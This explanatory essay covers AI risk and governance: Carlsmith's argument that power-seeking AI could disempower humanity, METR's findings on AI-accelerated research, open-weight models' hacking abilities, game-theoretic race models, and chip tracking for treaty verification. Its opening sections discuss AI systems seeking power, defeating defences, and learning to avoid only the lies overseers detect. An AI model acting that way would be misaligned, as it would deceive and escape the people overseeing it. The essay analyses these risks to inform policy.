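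Carlsmith thinks such a system would face serious obstacles. It would need computing power, which is expensive and in demand. To develop new technology, it would need laboratories, workers and experiments, which outsiders can notice. It would have to hack through the defences of its time, which other AI systems might help run. Even if it were better than any individual person, it would not necessarily be better than a large, well-equipped organisation. He also expects early failures in weaker systems, which he calls warning shots, to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and most of the world has avoided human cloning.

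He nevertheless gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause. The improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests could therefore reflect either a real solution or models getting better at avoiding detection, and the percentages alone don't show which. Finally, people can recognise a danger and still fail to act. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

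Anthropic's own case that its current models are safe has a similar structure. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that its tests have missed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm if they did. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, the long record of harmless behaviour by earlier models would be a poor guide to the next one.

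The "normal technology" school expects people to have more time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. In their main example, medicine, clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs much faster. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

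They therefore see alignment as only one of many defences. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They call it the most neglected part of the response. This argument is persuasive even for someone who fears loss of control, because a hospital that can run without its computers for a week is safer from both a rogue AI system and ordinary criminals.

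The argument about slow change is harder to apply. A drug company waits for regulators because it needs their permission. A system that people had lost control of would not ask for permission, so only some of the delays that slow lawful uses of AI would slow it. Some obstacles would remain, including the physical ones on Carlsmith's list. But AI companies' work to improve their own models, an important activity, faces few of these delays even when it is lawful.

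### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Even a mild version of Good's intelligence explosion would leave people less time to correct mistakes. The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them.

A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. The team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not pay METR for the work (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

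METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

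The figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

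Twice the progress takes much more than twice the research effort, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion. Her calculation has three stages:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, is two to three times.
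2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that progress rises with the square root of labour when experimental computing is unchanged. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as much labour.
3. Easy discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour still. She settles on roughly ten times, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

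The answer depends heavily on the second stage. If labour counted for 70% and computing for 30%, the same improvement would take only about 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. Her larger point is that the process could speed itself up, and she says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the finding as confirmation of the laboratories' warnings. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

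Kapoor and colleagues also take AI research by AI seriously, but they think most tests measure the wrong thing. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones, such as deciding which question is worth studying. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's figures do not refute this, since much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial advance on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

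But AI can speed up research without fully automating it. METR made this point in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic's assessments have since moved towards METR's. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) stated that the company's measurements did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate and a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026). In the review, METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

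Faster AI progress leaves less time to correct problems, though it isn't evidence that a model has the wrong aims. If the pace doubles, a serious warning that would have come two years before a dangerous system comes only one year before it, while legislatures and treaty negotiators work no faster.

### Putting a number on the argument

Carlsmith's report asked whether, by 2070, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each premise of the argument a probability, which lets readers see where they disagree. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

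| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that would | 40% | 20.8% |
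| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The result changes in proportion to each premise's probability, so raising the third from 40% to 80% would give about 10%, and lowering it to 10% would give 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises together, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

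He acknowledges that splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If each premise is given 80%, six premises produce a total of 26% and ten produce 11%. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to his own numbers. He also notes that the list leaves out some routes to the same disaster, which makes the total too low if the individual figures are right. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which biases his estimate upward.

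The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the first two premises. AI systems have settled famous mathematical problems and broken into real computers, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both premises at 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the total to just under 10%. This is a simplification, because Carlsmith allowed for decades of alignment research before 2070. If the systems arrive much sooner, the third premise also becomes more likely.

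The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The o3 experiment and the poor generalisation that Lindsey describes support it, while the success of some safety training and the drop in sandbox violations count against it. All of this evidence comes from models that people can still test, correct and withdraw. The premise is about whether the same methods will work on systems that can predict and resist correction, and today's models are an imperfect guide to that.

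Current evidence mostly cannot test the fourth and fifth premises. No AI system has done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and the known incidents ended once people found them. METR's assessment suggests that people may have less time to respond than Carlsmith assumed, but it cannot show how a struggle for control would go. The sixth premise is largely a judgement about value, which no experiment can settle.

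Most of the disagreement with the "normal technology" school therefore concerns premises four and five. Kapoor and colleagues give no figure, but a reader who shares their confidence in institutions and safeguards might put each of those premises at 10%. With the first two at 100% and the third at Carlsmith's 40%, the total would be about 0.4%, or one chance in 260. Using Carlsmith's figures for the fourth and fifth premises instead would raise it to one chance in ten.

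## Why no company or country can remove the danger alone

A model built in one country can harm people in another, whether or not developers are racing each other. Separately, a developer that holds back may leave the work to a less careful rival, which would be a problem even if no model ever left the building where it was trained.

### How the harm crosses borders

A trained model is a file, and the laws of the country that produced it are hard to enforce once someone abroad has a copy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any laboratory could stop a determined state from obtaining its models. Spies can bribe or blackmail staff, and some staff may leak secrets out of conviction. Key information leaked to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Stricter security would help, but it might put off talented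 researchers, and concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to attack.

Often nobody needs to steal a model's weights, because developers of open-weight models publish them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each model's weights became public with the date a closed model, one whose weights stay private, first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

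| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By 3 December 2026, it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lag is probably longer.

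The gap between open-weight models and the strongest closed models is also longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this gap as preparation time, when defenders who have the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

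A software fix can help attackers, because anyone who studies it can work out what the flaw was before many users have installed the fix. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and an attacker can reach them from any country.

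There is less evidence of actual harm. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a reported case from August in which suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an unnamed Asian country. But the case rests on suspicion, and the firm is a defence contractor that urges more spending on such technology. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that AI's cyber risks started to materialise in October, when a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed. But he reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system for dealing with the flaws is working.

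Biological weapons are the other common worry. An AI model could give expert advice to someone without training, but that person would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Nobody can safely test how far the advice would take them, so the danger is harder to prove than that of hacking. The consequences would also be harder to contain, because a contagious disease does not stay in the country where someone released it. A developer that blocks dangerous questions on its own servers cannot block them on a copy someone else runs at home.

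### What one developer's restraint achieves

Moonshot, a Beijing company, tried to limit this kind of harm by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so that the model would not extend what freely available AI can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

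| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. This is not surprising, because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. The cuts affected would-be attackers even less, because they could use DeepSeek's model instead. It was the best open-weight model on this test and scored 4.8 points below the version that Moonshot held back, so it offset about half of the cuts' effect.

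AISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated corporate networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did about as well on three of them as Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. It was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, though neither model completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

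Still, Moonshot accepted a lower score though no treaty required it to, which counts against the view that competitors never hold back. Its restraint would have achieved more if DeepSeek had done the same.

### The race as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose that two states can each restrain themselves or race to build more capable AI, and that each values the possible outcomes like this:

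| This state's choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

This result depends on giving racing alone a value of 4. A state that races alone might lose control of what it builds, or provoke a war before it finishes. Suppose these dangers reduce the value to 2. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, or when *p* is above 50%. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to.

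Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, starting from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a rival government would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system's abilities would also have to rise very fast to give such an advantage, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

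Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with values of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth *p* + 1, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That follows from their numbers, but nobody has measured the value of mutual restraint. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might value racing alone above mutual restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

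A government that fears superintelligence might still choose to build it. In another of their examples, American leaders are 90% sure that they could control a superintelligence. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. They build it because the chance of the worst outcome is 10% if they do and 20% if they hold back. If inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, they would stop for the same reason.

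*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage, a catastrophe would hit everyone, and the players race however large the catastrophe is. The simplest case is a state that is certain its rival will race. If disaster is equally likely whoever wins, the state faces the same expected harm whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result because in their model one side's restraint can persuade the other to hold back. The key question is whether a state can influence its rival's choice, as an agreement is meant to do.

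Inspections can make restraint rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, and the other side then starts racing too, so the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Against a rival that is complying, cheating has an expected payoff of *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4, or 4 − 3*d*. Restraint has a payoff of 3, so it is the better choice when *d* is above one third.

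A state that doubts its rival needs a higher chance of detecting cheating. If the rival keeps its word with probability *p*, and each side's checks work equally well, restraint is the better choice when the chance of detection, *d*, is above 1/(1 + 2*p*). This threshold is one half for a state that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch the cheat in time for the other side to respond, because discovering a secret superintelligence after it is finished would not reduce the cheat's payoff to 1.

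### Why racers cut corners

Developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that choice in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

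Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *L*.

1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *L*.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − *L* to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
4. The second team overtakes if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means if *s* is greater than *L*/*e*.

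The leader can adopt a safety level of at most *L*/*e*, where *L* is its lead and *e* is the hostility between teams. When each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If better relations halved the hostility, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4, just as doubling the lead would.

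Adding competitors increases the danger. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *e* is 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 75% with four.

In the model, information can add to the danger. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the closer a team knows its rival to be, the more it cuts its precautions. Governments that only publish how advanced their AI is could therefore make a race more dangerous, whereas inspections that confirm nobody is racing would reduce the danger.

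Safety and speed conflict less in practice than in the model. Some safety work makes a product more useful, since customers want agents that do what they are told. But developers still have to decide how long to test a finished AI system while a competitor prepares its own release.

### A company that dropped its promise to stop

Anthropic's safety policy originally committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its main reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped while others continued. The careful developer would also find it harder to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

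This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, with Anthropic unwilling to accept the payoff of 0 for restraining itself alone. But a company interested only in profit would give the same explanation, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A promise to stop if the leading competitors also stopped would be more informative, because Anthropic would lose little if they refused and would have to stop if they agreed.

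On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning against it. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

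A company can ask for a rule that binds everyone and refuse to follow it alone without contradicting itself, so the charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks. Amodei has asked for such rules since September. The critics have a stronger argument about the effect on other developers. Each developer that continues gives its competitors another reason to believe that stopping would achieve nothing, especially if it is known for caution.

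A national government could end this part of the problem without a treaty. American law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, so none would have to stop alone, but it cannot bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek in the same way. On Raschka's figures, if American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their pace, the best Chinese open-weight model would catch up with the best American product in about three months. It might take longer in practice, because developers who are behind learn from those ahead, and the Chinese companies would have less to learn as they closed the gap.

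### Keeping a large national lead

If the leader's caution depends on its lead, extending that lead is one alternative to an agreement, which is part of the case for export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has changed the limits several times.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. But some chips get past the export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

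The United States' sevenfold advantage over China in computing power has not produced a comparable lead in models. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a sevenfold shortage would by itself put China about 21 months behind. The measured gaps are three to seven months. The comparison is rough, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few large training runs, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the shortage in other ways, such as learning from American models and published research.

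Benchmarks may make the American lead look smaller than it is. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". But when American and British government evaluators had it carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

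Even a one-year lead in AI would help only if the leader used it to work on safety, and American companies mostly use theirs to compete with one another. Export controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded. They can limit how many large models China trains and how many copies it runs, which provides more time but doesn't determine how anyone will use it.

A very long lead would create its own danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, don't know how close the project is, or think they can win. If rivals don't understand the stakes, there is no reason to race them. The project is unlikely to stay secret, because it needs enormous data centres. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and leaves no time for caution. On this reasoning, a lead long enough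 to make the leader safe from competition would make it a target for attack. The argument is strongest for a decisive advantage and much weaker for an ordinary commercial lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a policy on this danger. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

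The threat of sabotage is attractive because it requires no signed agreement and no trust. In the payoff table, it works just like inspection. A state no longer gains by racing alone if the probability that a rival would wreck its project and leave it with a payoff of 1 is above one third. But the rival has to discover the project and succeed in stopping it. With a 60% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of successful sabotage, the combined probability is 30%, which is too low to deter the state.

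A state that relies on sabotage to stop a rival's AI project needs much of the information an inspector would need, and has to get it without the rival's help. It also has to decide how much progress is too much. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would be a response to research, which may look alarming from outside but be harmless. Sabotage prompted by a false alarm could start a war. States that expect sabotage would also have reason to bury their data centres or spread training over many sites, which would make the next project harder to find and stop.

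Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which direct military conflict regularly broke out between the leader and the players who had fallen behind. People take risks in games that they might not take in office, so the result is only suggestive, but such conflict is what deterrence is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of it could help enforce an agreement. That is a more plausible use of the threat, because under a treaty each side would know in advance which actions the other would not tolerate.

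Deterrence also does little to prevent misuse. A threat to bomb a government's data centre will not stop a criminal who is running a downloaded model on rented machines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not claim that it would, and they pair deterrence with measures to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

### Whether the race is overstated

All these models assume that states want to be first. If AI changes the world gradually, as the "normal technology" school expects, a country's strength will depend more on how widely its businesses and armed forces use AI than on who invents it. Katzke and Futerman agree that in this case other states could keep up and the first developer would gain no decisive advantage. States would then have little reason to race to superintelligence, though they would still compete as they do in other industries.

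*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, held by supporters of racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

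The trust dilemma shows how a race could start because people expected one. Suppose two governments each think there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back. If each needs that chance to be at least 50%, both hold back. Then a politician in one country announces a national effort to win, and the other government's estimate falls to 40%. It starts racing, which seems to prove the politician right. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, but Katzke and Futerman noted in December 2024 that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy.

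Moonshot publishes its weights, which gives its best work to its rivals, and this also fits poorly with a race for sole control. But the company's behaviour is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if it believed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive. The commercial race doesn't depend on military plans. American companies compete with one another for customers and investors, and would continue to do so even if both governments declared that there was no military race to win.

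## Finding out who has the computers to build powerful AI

Inspections can make restraint rational, but only if they are likely to catch cheating. Inspectors have to know that a computer exists before they can check what it is doing. Otherwise a state could open its declared data centres to inspectors and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing an AI agreement and finds that they focus more on chips inspectors already know about than on undeclared chips. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limits on training get stricter.

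### Why the search starts with chips

Building a frontier model takes data, skilled people, good methods and chips. Anyone can copy data in seconds, and people carry methods in their heads, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they were made and track each one to the data centre that installed it. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

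Data centres are a less reliable target than chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend watching both but relying mainly on chips, partly because developers are learning to make many separate data centres work as one. They also point out that fewer governments have to cooperate if fewer countries have large numbers of chips. Chips are now very concentrated. The United States had nearly three-quarters of the most advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so China would have far more to inspect there than the United States would in China.

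### What a forbidden training run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a little under half of an H100's peak.

1. The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip.
2. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 29,000 chips.
3. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

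If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a run just above it would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts for the same hundred days. This limit, a hundred times stricter, would forbid more of the dangerous work, but it would be much harder to police because the chips could fit in an ordinary building.

A fixed limit also gets harder to police. The larger run would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts if its owner waited a year for it to finish. And if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

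### Declarations and sales records

An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech system that could start immediately, in which international inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But a country that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off its list. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, makes the general point that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks.

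Sales records provide one such check. If a company bought 50,000 chips and declared 40,000, it would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how well this method could work with public information, using data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million included 1.12 million that it could attribute only to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

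That is only 5% of the total, but about 35 times what the larger run in the example needs. A million chips in one place would draw more than a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so nobody could hide them. They would be much less conspicuous if they were spread over many buildings.

Open sources can also show that an official figure is too low. In the *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), the intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP added up China's data-centre plans and found more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity, well above the official targets. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so this would very roughly equal 750,000 H100s at peak speed.

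### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls have already tested how well records can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch based this figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up the missing or diverted chips alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations could be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the amount each was likely to sell, and got about 700,000. The agreement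 between the two is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling had been detected, with a central guess of 25% based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it there. In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has been proven. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

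C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. Trade records evidently reveal some smuggling routes, but they are a poor measure of how much is smuggled.

A treaty might do better. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so American investigators have had little help there. Under an agreement it had signed, China would have to cooperate. But the smugglers so far have mostly been businesses seeking profit, and a government that had decided to cheat could use its customs service and spies to help smuggle chips.

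Epoch's central guess of 25% is below the one-third chance of detection that made restraint worthwhile in the simplest version of the inspection game. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch's is the share of smuggled chips that became public knowledge, and a secret project would have to hide every shipment. If it needed five shipments, and investigators had an independent 25% chance of noticing each, their chance of noticing at least one would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. They would still have to work out where the other chips had gone.

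### Chips that report their location

Chips could also report where they are. In the system that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known places around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the message has to go there and back. Timing the replies to several servers narrows down where the chip is.

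This method needs no visits, and it can reveal a chip's general location without giving away the exact building. Its weak point is the secret digital key that identifies each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method. It also covers only new chips and older ones fitted with an extra processor.

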